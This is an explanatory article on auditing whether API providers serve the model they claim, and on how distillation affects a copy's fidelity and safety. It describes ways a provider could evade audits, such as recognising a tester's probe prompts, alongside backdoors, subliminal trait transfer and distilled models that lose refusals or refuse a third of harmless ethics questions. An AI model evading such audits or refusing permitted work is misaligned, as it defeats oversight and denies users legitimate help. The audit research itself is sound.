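Both of these tests look for any difference, so with enough samples they may flag a replica for using "Hello" more often than "Hi", which a shop would accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead test one behaviour and allow a stated amount of change. The tester chooses this tolerance and a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, such as an automatic toxicity rating.

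The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary $1. For each prompt, both models answer and the function scores the answers. A small neural network, trained only on the results so far, bets on how the two scores will differ, and the money is multiplied by

(1 + *f*(*b*) − *f*(*b*′)) / exp(*ε*)

where *b* is the original's score, *b*′ is the replica's, *f* is the network's output and *ε* is the tolerance. If the replica has changed by no more than the tolerance, no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. The probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most one in 20. A tester who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

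This remains true if the tester checks the balance after every prompt and stops as soon as it reaches $20. An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this, because recalculating it after every prompt gives it many chances to fall below 5% by luck. Betting also finds large changes quickly. If the network finds a pattern that increases the balance by 2% per prompt, the balance passes $20 after about 150 prompts.

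Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training and saved ten copies of each during the fine-tuning. When set to flag any change, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for copies that had changed more. When they compared each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

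They also used the original to set the tolerance. In one experiment, *ε* was the change in toxicity scores from running Llama 3 with different sampling settings. The test flagged all five copies they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic copy, which was fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

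In a second experiment, the tolerance was how much translation quality changed when examples were added to the prompt. Nearly every test detected the switch from Llama 3 to Aya 23, a multilingual model, after only 100 samples. Aya translated much better than Llama, so a detection can mean that quality has improved.

The test covers only what the scoring function measures. A toxicity score won't show that a replica grants too many refunds, and nobody has a reliable score for behaviour such as deception. Richter and colleagues also say the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The test compares the overall distribution of scores, not the scores for each prompt. If the replica were rude to the customers the original treated politely and polite to the others, the two distributions could match and the test would find no difference.

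The three tests suit different testers:

| Test | Access needed | Answers from the replica | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both models | About 250 (25 prompts, ten times each) | Most 4-bit and 8-bit compression, fine-tuning and swaps, but rarely a change from 32 to 16 bits |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The original's weights; text from the replica | 100 (100 prompts, once each) | 4-bit compression, fine-tuning, hidden prompts and swaps, but not 8-bit compression reliably |
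| Behaviour shift auditing | Text from both models and a way to score it | About 100 to several thousand | Changes in one chosen behaviour that exceed the tolerance |

The first two rows show different results for 8-bit compression because the experiments differed. Gao and colleagues used more answers, longer answers and a higher temperature, and their altered model answered every request. None of the tests can establish that two models are equivalent, because a larger sample might reveal a difference that a smaller one missed.

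### Token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In that case, a single request can reveal a change that would not show in the text.

Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" to each model ten times and request one token of output each time. They average each token's log probability over the ten requests, measure the difference between the two models' averages, and get a p-value by shuffling the labels that show which model each response came from. The averaging and shuffling keep ordinary server noise from being flagged as a difference between the models.

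They tried this on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. The measure was the probability that a test gives an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one, where guessing would achieve 0.5:

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions, compared one by one | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

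Token probabilities revealed changes as small as one step of fine-tuning or the removal of about one weight in 1,000. The test based on MMLU algebra questions also worked surprisingly well. It ran each question ten times and compared the models' accuracy on each one separately, so gains on some questions could not cancel out losses on others.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, for example, and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new chip or software version, and many of these changes may not have affected any customer. It also can't be used on most endpoints, because it needs probabilities and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned them. A provider could also easily recognize a customer who sends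 "x" every hour and treat that customer differently.

### Fixed random seeds

These tests are difficult largely because the model draws each token at random. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this difficulty by having the provider and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's random draws.

Many engines, including vLLM, draw a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. In the refund example, the scores are 4 for "Deny", 2 for "Escalate" and 1 for "Approve". Suppose the seed produces the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and 0.3. The totals are then 4.2, 3.5 and 1.3, so the original must answer "Deny". If the provider returns "Escalate", its total is 0.7 short of the highest, far more than rounding errors would normally explain. A shortfall of 0.001 would probably be harmless. The tester averages these shortfalls over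 many tokens.

When an honest provider and the tester used the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of one long answer. It also detected 8-bit compression, where the rank-based test had failed, within a few thousand tokens.

The tester needs the original's weights, and the provider has to accept a seed and use a known method of drawing tokens. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so anyone can already check an open-weight model that way. But a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations. This version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it requires more cooperation from the provider.

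### When honest copies differ

A test can wrongly flag the original model as swapped if it runs with a hidden prompt, a different temperature, or a setting that discourages repetition. The obvious remedy is to run the original under many legitimate settings and raise the alarm threshold until all of them pass.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 to 19 settings for each type of test, and the older methods then failed to detect a simulated provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the MMD test and the rank-based test both had zero power. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and were promoting a competing method. But an additional check of the MMD test, closer to its original design, also gave zero power, even when the provider substituted 25% of the answers.

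API-TAIL is designed to distinguish a substitute model from the original model run with different settings. A changed setting tends to make all the answers slightly more or less likely under the original model. A substitute model adds some answers that are very unlikely under the original, while the rest stay normal. API-TAIL finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical of the original, which removes the general shift, and then counts the answers that still look extreme.

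On 26 real endpoints with no sign of unusual treatment, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. These are the chances of detecting a provider that sells Qwen3.8 27B but answers 10% of 200 requests with something else:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
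| Qwen3.6 27B, from Qwen's developer | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are the same model, the previous release of the one being sold, hosted differently, so hosting can determine whether the test detects a substitute. On long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power stayed at 7% or less even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release.

*IRIS*, a method described in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), also deals with providers that mix models. It prompts the model for random output, runs a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will need, and estimates the share of traffic sent to the substitute.

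API-TAIL also rarely flagged 4-bit endpoints on short answers (in at most 1.3% of audits), partly because Mei and colleagues had included 4-bit copies among the legitimate settings. A buyer who considers 4-bit compression a breach of contract would have to remove those copies from the legitimate settings and recalibrate the test.

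## How closely does a model trained on another's answers match it?

A distilled student starts as a different model and becomes more like its teacher by training on the teacher's answers, unlike a compressed model, which starts as a copy of the original and drifts away from it. How closely the student matches the teacher depends on the student model, the examples and the training method. In every experiment described here on a realistic task, the student fell well short of matching the teacher.

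### Students that learn the task but not the teacher

Researchers had mostly judged distilled students by their accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) also measured how often students gave the teacher's answer. The models were mainly image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list.

In an easy test, a student model learned to read handwritten digits from a teacher model with the same design. As expected, the two agreed on over 99% of new images. The teacher was only about 85% accurate, so the student had copied most of its mistakes.

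The next test used small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the teacher's design, so a perfect match was possible in principle, but student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of new photographs. The student could be more accurate than its teacher, but as its training set grew, it agreed with the teacher more often and became less accurate. When the teacher was instead a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

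Students also disagreed with their teachers on images they had trained on, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the mismatch. One student matched its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student still settled on a different solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Someone distilling a private model can't do this, because they don't have the teacher's weights.

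Agreement also needs a baseline, because two good models often agree by both being right. If one model is 95% accurate and an unrelated one is 75% accurate, they must agree on at least 70% of questions. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Later work found the same shortfall. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between student and teacher never reached 100%, whatever the size of the dataset. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found that distillation helped the smallest most. On four of six maths benchmarks, they found no clear relation between a student's performance and how often it gave the teacher's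 final answer. On the other two, the relation was negative. "Performance" here probably means the improvement from distillation, so a big improvement is poor evidence of a close copy, but the negative relation doesn't show that agreeing with the teacher made students worse at maths.

### The imitators of ChatGPT

By early 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to have nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitators on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

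Factual questions gave a very different result. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions people have typed into a search engine, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Starting model | Before imitation | After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on varied conversations made the models worse at these questions. Training on about 6,000 narrowly chosen examples closed more than half of the 13B model's gap with ChatGPT, so imitating ChatGPT on one task worked much better than imitating it on everything at once.

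The raters had been responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator trained on the most data also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for LLaMA without this training. When Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same questions again, it used a list again 83% of the time. The imitator also matched ChatGPT's tone and length almost as closely as ChatGPT's own second answers did. A tester who compared only these features could have passed a model that answered fewer than half as many factual questions correctly as ChatGPT did.

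### What has changed since 2023

Labs now distil on a far larger scale. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Claude exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at least 1,000 times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset, although he had to guess the length of each exchange.

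The students are also much stronger before they see a teacher's answers, and they do more training afterwards. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes the teacher's answers as a way to start a model on a new kind of task. The lab then generates and filters more data and runs extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for good results.

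Students no longer have to lag behind their teachers. Lambert cites a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits this largely to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. The strongest teacher is also not always the best one. Developers of open models have often got better results from a smaller teacher, and Ramesh and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student learned more from a 7-billion-weight teacher than from one twice that size.

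Lambert trains models, but his posts are commentary and include no measurements of what the Chinese labs did. If his account is right, Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about the student's ability is out of date, but their warning about its fidelity to the teacher still applies. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for solving the task, but doesn't reward it for continuing to do so in the teacher's way unless the lab adds a reward for that.

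### A guessing game

Much of the research on fidelity compares predictions of the next token, which *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) describes as a local notion of fidelity. A customer sees whole answers, and two answers can mean the same thing while differing in format, caution or some other detail the customer relies on. Munawar Hasan's *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, from May 2026, asks whether a judge can tell which model wrote them. The formal version is a game:

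1. The organiser secretly picks a bit *b* at random, where 0 means the teacher and 1 means the student.
2. The judge sends at most *q* prompts, and the chosen model answers all of them. The judge may use earlier answers to choose later prompts.
3. Within a computing budget *t*, the judge makes a guess, *b*′.

The judge's distinguishing advantage is how far its success rate is from chance:

Advantage = | Pr(*b*′ = *b*) − ½ |

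It is 0 for a judge that does no better than a coin toss and ½ for one that is always right. The vertical bars also give ½ to a judge that is always wrong, because anyone could reverse its guesses.

A student is (*ε*, *q*, *t*, 𝔸)-indistinguishable from its teacher on a stated prompt distribution if no judge in the class 𝔸, using at most *q* prompts and *t* units of computation, has an advantage above *ε* in telling the two apart. If *ε* is 0.05, every such judge is right at most 55% of the time.

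The best advantage a judge can get from one answer is always half the total variation. The refund shop's replica approves 10 percentage points more requests than the original and denies 10 points fewer, so the total variation is 0.10. A judge that knows both models' probabilities and sees one answer should guess "replica" after "Approve", "original" after "Deny", and at random after "Escalate". It will be right 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.05. Real judges don't know the probabilities, so they usually do worse, and a low advantage may only mean that the judge was weak.

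### Hasan's experiment

Hasan used two pairs of small open models. A 3-billion-weight Qwen taught a 0.5-billion-weight one, and a 3-billion-weight Llama taught a 1-billion-weight one. The 5,000 prompts covered ten categories:

- general questions
- reasoning
- coding
- summarising
- style and format
- ambiguous requests
- safety-sensitive requests
- conflicting instructions
- technical subjects
- robustness, meaning prompts with typos, rewording or other noise

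Hasan trained each student on the teacher's answers to 4,000 of these prompts and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The training used LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

To measure similarity, Hasan used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the vectors. A score of 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. Hasan also trained two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to predict from a prompt and one answer whether the teacher or the student had written the answer. For Qwen only, a 3-billion-weight Llama received both answers and had to pick the teacher's.

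| Measure | Qwen student before | Qwen student after | Llama student before | Llama student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the teacher | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| DistilBERT judge correct | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa judge correct | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama judge correct, comparing two answers | 65.8% | 58.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Distillation clearly made the students harder to identify, but the similarity scores are difficult to interpret on their own. DistilBERT could still recognise the student with a seemingly high score of 0.788 more than three times in four. Hasan also doesn't report how similar two of the teacher's own answers to the same prompt would be, so we don't know what score a perfect copy would get.

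A measure of closeness can also mislead if it scores a student by how predictable its text is to the teacher. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that the student can raise such a score by repeating itself. Measuring how well the student predicts the teacher's text avoids this problem.

The abstract of Hasan's paper gives the Llama judge's result, in which the advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081. But the formal definition uses the strongest judge, which for the distilled Qwen student was DistilBERT, with an advantage of 0.098. The choice of judge mattered even more for the distilled Llama student, because a tester who used only RoBERTa would have found almost no difference from the teacher.

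**Inconsistent judgements.** The figure of 0.081 also leaves out nearly half of the Llama judge's decisions. Language models often pick an answer because it comes first or second, so Hasan showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it picked the same answer both times. The judge did so on 64.4% of pairs before distillation and 53.4% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

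When the judge changed its mind, it was right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs was exactly 50%. If we count them, its overall accuracy for the distilled student is

0.534 × 58.1% + 0.466 × 50% = 54.3%

The advantage is then about 0.043, down from 0.102 before distillation. Distillation still made the teacher harder to pick out, but the judge was much worse at the task than one would think from the 58.1% figure. If the judge saw all 1,000 test prompts, 534 pairs were consistent, and its true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be from 54% to 62%.

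The Llama judge was still best at telling the copy from the original on style and format, robustness, technical and coding prompts. It was closer to chance on general questions, summaries, ambiguous requests and safety-sensitive requests. A trained classifier, by contrast, was most accurate for Qwen on the safety-sensitive prompts, at 58.3%. It also scored exactly 50.0% in six of the ten categories. A classifier that gave every answer the same label would get that score too, so some of these results may mean that the classifier failed rather than that the copy matched the original.

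More training data helped, but with diminishing returns. The Qwen student's similarity score rose from 0.788 to 0.834 with the first 500 answers, and to only 0.862 with all 4,000. Choosing the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most worked no better than choosing prompts at random within each category.

These results probably overstate how closely the students match their teachers. Hasan generated the prompts from templates, so the test prompts resembled the training prompts more than a real customer's would. Each student also came from the same model family as its teacher. The game lets a judge choose its prompts in response to earlier answers, but none of the judges in the experiment did so.

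### From one prompt to a hundred

An advantage of 0.081 seems small, but it comes from a judge that decides on one prompt at a time. Suppose a judge is right 58.1% of the time and gets many pairs of answers, with all the answers in one pile from the teacher and all those in the other from the student. It makes a guess on each pair and then goes with the majority. If the guesses are independent, its chance of identifying the teacher's pile grows quickly:

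| Number of guesses | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 11 | 71% |
| 101 | 95% |
| 301 | 99.8% |

The Llama judge would need about 190 prompts to make 101 consistent guesses, because it would have to discard nearly half the prompts. Even so, a student that is hard to recognise from one answer can be easy to recognise from the answers collected in an afternoon. A claim that the advantage is below 0.1 therefore means little without the number of prompts.

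The guesses probably aren't independent, though. The judge may rely on a few clues, such as the length of an answer or the use of bullet points. A clue that leads to a wrong guess on one request for a bulleted list may well do the same on the next. Prompts made from the same template make such repeated errors more likely. If the correlation between any two guesses were only 0.05, 101 of them would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the majority would be right about 75% of the time.

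A judge could also do better than a simple majority by noticing that formatting identified the student and then sending only formatting prompts. The 95% therefore only illustrates how small differences add up, and it could be too high or too low for a real judge.

### Habits in using tools

Models that work as agents can resemble each other in what they do as well as in what they write. Suppose the shop asks an agent to cancel an order. The agent has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the order first and checking afterwards that the cancellation worked are optional. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) uses optional steps like these to look for signs of distillation.

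For each task, Yang and colleagues counted a tool as required if every model that succeeded had used it, and as optional if only some had. Calls to required tools make unrelated models look alike. Including these calls raised agreement with Claude by an average of 12.2 percentage points for models from other companies.

The main measure, Action Graph Similarity, averages three scores. The first is the share of optional tools that both models used or both skipped. The second compares the order in which the models act, such as whether they look something up before changing it or retry after an error. The third compares how they use the result of one tool call in later calls.

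To test the measure on a known case, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 customer-service conversations by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then compared it with Claude and with DeepSeek R1, a control model that had not taught it:

| Measure | Similarity to Claude | Similarity to DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action Graph Similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
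| Order of steps | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Graph edit distance, as a similarity | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |

The student became more like its teacher and less like the control, which serves the same purpose as Stanton and colleagues' second teacher. Similarity measured by graph edit distance, an older method that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of calls into the other, rose by 0.23 for Claude but also by 0.20 for R1. Most of that increase probably came from the student getting better at the tasks.

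The score of 0.99 for reusing results is less impressive than it seems, because it compares the proportions between three numbers and largely ignores their size. One of the three is the length of the longest chain of linked calls. Suppose two agents each take half of their inputs from earlier results and never use a result twice, but one works in chains of two calls and the other in chains of six. They would still score about 0.99.

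### Descent without equivalence

Yang and colleagues also compared 18 commercial and open models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest model from outside Anthropic was the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, at 82.7%, almost level with Anthropic's Opus 4.1 at 83.0%. On optional tools alone, Kimi was closer than Opus.

This fits Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but doesn't prove it. All eight models that Yang and colleagues compared with both Claude and GPT-5 were closer to Claude, and DeepSeek R1 leaned towards Claude more than Kimi did. The software around a model can also make it resemble another. On 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a simple agent program, but on 76% in OpenHands, which gives agents more detailed instructions.

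Still, resemblance can be good evidence that one model was trained on another's answers, because a tester needs only a few shared habits that are rare in unrelated models. If 5% of unrelated models and 60% of models trained on Claude's answers have some odd habit, finding it in a model multiplies the odds of such training by 12. Finding three independent habits like it multiplies the odds by 1,728. Some Chinese models have even produced answers identifying them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs.

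A few telling matches can show that one model descends from another, even if the two don't behave alike in general. Someone who wants a replacement also needs to know how they differ. Yang and colleagues trained the student themselves, so its descent is certain, yet it still disagreed with Claude on about 40% of the optional tools. In the refund shop, one of those tools might check whether a customer has already been refunded.

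## Do refusals and other safety behaviour carry over to a copy?

A copy that loses its original's refusals can do more harm than an agent that skips the check for an earlier refund, which costs the shop some money. Such a copy might, for example, read out a stored card number to a caller who hasn't proved who they are. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning the measures that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

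The announcement includes no test results to support this claim. Anthropic also benefits if people believe it, because Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and argues for export controls on AI chips in the same announcement. The claim may still be right, and several groups have tested similar claims on smaller models.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the refusals come from its weights. The developer can also run other software around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls these model-level and system-level safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

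A student can't copy the system-level safeguards, because they aren't part of the model. Suppose the refund shop's software blocks any answer that contains a card number and sends a standard apology instead. Someone who trains a student on the shop's answers may collect some of these apologies, and the student may learn to write similar ones. But no software will check the student's answers unless the student's owner adds it.

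The same thing happens when someone downloads an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model. People who have the weights can often reverse the refusal training too. So even a perfect copy of the weights can be less safe than the service it came from, just as K2 made more invalid tool calls without Moonshot's Enforcer.

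Anthropic is therefore right about system-level safeguards. Whether a student picks up the refusals that come from the teacher's weights is harder to establish.

### The medical study

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested the effect of training on only harmless questions. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, an open medical model, and used 25,000 of the answers to train a Llama-3 8B student. The whole process cost about $12.

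They then gave 50 handwritten harmful requests to the teacher, the student and an untrained copy of Llama. The requests covered ten subjects, including drug misuse and dangerous home procedures. Another model, Llama Guard, judged whether each answer was safe. They repeated the test with 5,000 requests written by a model:

| Model | Unsafe answers to the 50 requests | 95% confidence interval | Unsafe answers to the 5,000 requests |
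|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron (teacher) | 33 (66%) | 52% to 78% | 48.9% |
| Llama before training | 23 (46%) | 33% to 60% | 47.7% |
| Llama after training (student) | 43 (86%) | 74% to 93% | 65.3% |

The intervals for the teacher and the student overlap slightly, but both models answered the same 50 requests, so we can compare them request by request. Their answers received different safety verdicts on ten requests. Since the student gave ten more unsafe answers than the teacher, the student's answer must have been the unsafe one all ten times. If each model were equally likely to give the unsafe answer, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 500 tests. The student was almost certainly less safe than its teacher on requests like these.

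The 5,000 requests support the same conclusion, but less strongly than 5,000 independent requests would. Many are near-duplicates, because a model produced them by rewording each of a small set of starting requests about 100 times.

The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the result. When Jahan and Sun compared training sets of different sizes, they listed 86% for 10,000 answers and left the result for 25,000 blank, so it isn't clear which student the headline figure describes. They also report that Meditron refused all but 14% of the 50 requests. If so, at least 26 of its answers were both refusals and unsafe, which suggests that at least one of the two measures is faulty.

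The study is also a poor test of whether safety transfers, because the teacher, Meditron, had little safe behaviour to pass on. It gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the handwritten requests, more than Llama did before training. The student also copied Meditron poorly. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, the student's answers to harmless medical questions scored 0.42 against Meditron's, lower than the 0.50 Llama scored before training. Jahan and Sun conclude that the medical skill transferred and the safety did not, but these scores don't show that the skill transferred.

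### Is it the copying or the extra training?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a teacher model. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen unintentionally (cited in Kini, Reddy and colleagues, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, 2026). One likely reason is that fine-tuning on thousands of examples in which a model answers every question rewards answering but never refusing.

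To find out how much of the damage comes from copying, researchers need to train the same student on the same harmless questions, but with answers that don't come from the model being copied. Jahan and Sun did not do this. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) came close in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small models that already had safety training on a public set of harmless instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning used the answers supplied with the instructions, and distillation also rewarded the student for matching a larger model's token probabilities.

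These are the shares of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, using two standard collections of such requests:

| Student | Collection | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
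| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Every student became less safe after both distillation and ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety slightly more than distillation for Qwen on both collections and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench. So a large part of the safety loss in studies like Jahan and Sun's could come from the extra training, regardless of who wrote the training answers.

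The format of the training text also mattered. The results above are for text in a chat template, which includes speaker markers. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled Gemma on text without the markers, its failure rate on SORRY-Bench was 19.2% instead of 51.4%. They tested every student in the chat format, so the students trained without markers may have kept more of their old behaviour in chats. Those students also learned less, judging by how closely their answers matched the reference answers.

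Gemma's failure rate rose sharply only when both the teacher and the student used the markers. When only the student used them, it was 18.3%, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most. Whatever the explanation, a formatting choice that a buyer would never hear about changed the failure rate by 32 percentage points.

An obvious remedy is to include the teacher's refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried this. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its responses. On a different set of harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. The students got worse:

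| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The change for Llama could be due to chance, but the other two appeared again when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training. About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful answers on sensitive subjects, such as controversial history, rather than plain refusals. Removing these answers from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students may have learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning when to stop, since they were trained only on o1-mini's final responses and not the reasoning behind them.

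### Better in some ways, worse in others

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled models that DeepSeek had made in 2025 by training other companies' models on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The test used harmful requests with extra text that encouraged the model to comply. On the AdvBench collection, the share of unsafe responses rose from 7.9% for Llama-3.1-70B to 58.6% for the distilled model made from it.

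The comparison is slightly biased against the student. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the answer or the reasoning written before it was unsafe, and the original Llama doesn't write out its reasoning first. That difference is unlikely to explain a 50-point increase.

A student made from Qwen3-8B improved in the same kind of test, with unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench falling from 16.1% before distillation to 9.0% after it. When Li and colleagues used a stronger type of attack, the rates were almost equal, at 36.5% before and 37.3% after, so the milder test alone would have made the student seem safer than the model it came from.

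Kini and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviour. They compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models from the same families:

| Behaviour | Instruction-trained models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals personal data after seeing examples of others revealing it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Reveals personal data after seeing examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% |
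| Gives a stereotyped answer | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Average toxicity score | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Refuses a harmless ethics question | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Declines to answer about events after its training data ended | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models were much better at protecting personal data but gave stereotyped answers twice as often. They refused about a third of harmless ethics questions but more often answered questions about events they could not have known about. If a seller averaged these results into one safety score, the improvements would hide the losses.

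Kini and colleagues did not test the teachers, so their results don't show whether the students became more or less like them. The students also may not have lost anything. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek made some of its students from models without instruction training, which may never have had the refusals and manners of the models in the left column.

### Repairing a student

If distillation has damaged a student, its owner could try to repair it instead of starting again. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, published a method for this. The owner supplies pairs of answers to the same prompts, one good and one bad. The owner also needs a general collection of text, because the original training data are often unavailable. The method then looks for new weights that make this total as small as possible:

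change in predictions on the general text + *β* × preference for bad answers + (*λ*/2) × (change in weights)²

The setting *β* controls how hard the method pushes towards the good answers, and *λ* controls how strongly it discourages large changes to the weights.

The repair improved the ethics measure by 5.3% to 8.6% and the truthfulness measure by 1.6% to 4.8% in students made from GPT-2, an old and very small model. The students became at most 1.6% worse at predicting text from their original task. Both measures are based on how strongly a student prefers good answers to bad ones, so an 8% improvement doesn't mean 8% fewer bad answers. Shubham and colleagues did not measure refusals.

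Repairing a student can also make it less faithful to its teacher, because the method moves it towards answers that someone has labelled good, and the teacher might have given answers labelled bad.

### Traits that transfer unseen

A student can also pick up behaviour that nobody meant to copy. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, through unrelated text, an effect known as subliminal learning. It worked best when the teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly failed between model families. It did work between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share their starting weights but were trained differently afterwards.

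The likely explanation is that the trait slightly shifts the probabilities of everything the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can most easily match those shifts by changing in the same way as the teacher, which also gives it the trait. In an unrelated model, the change that best matches the teacher's text may have nothing to do with the trait.

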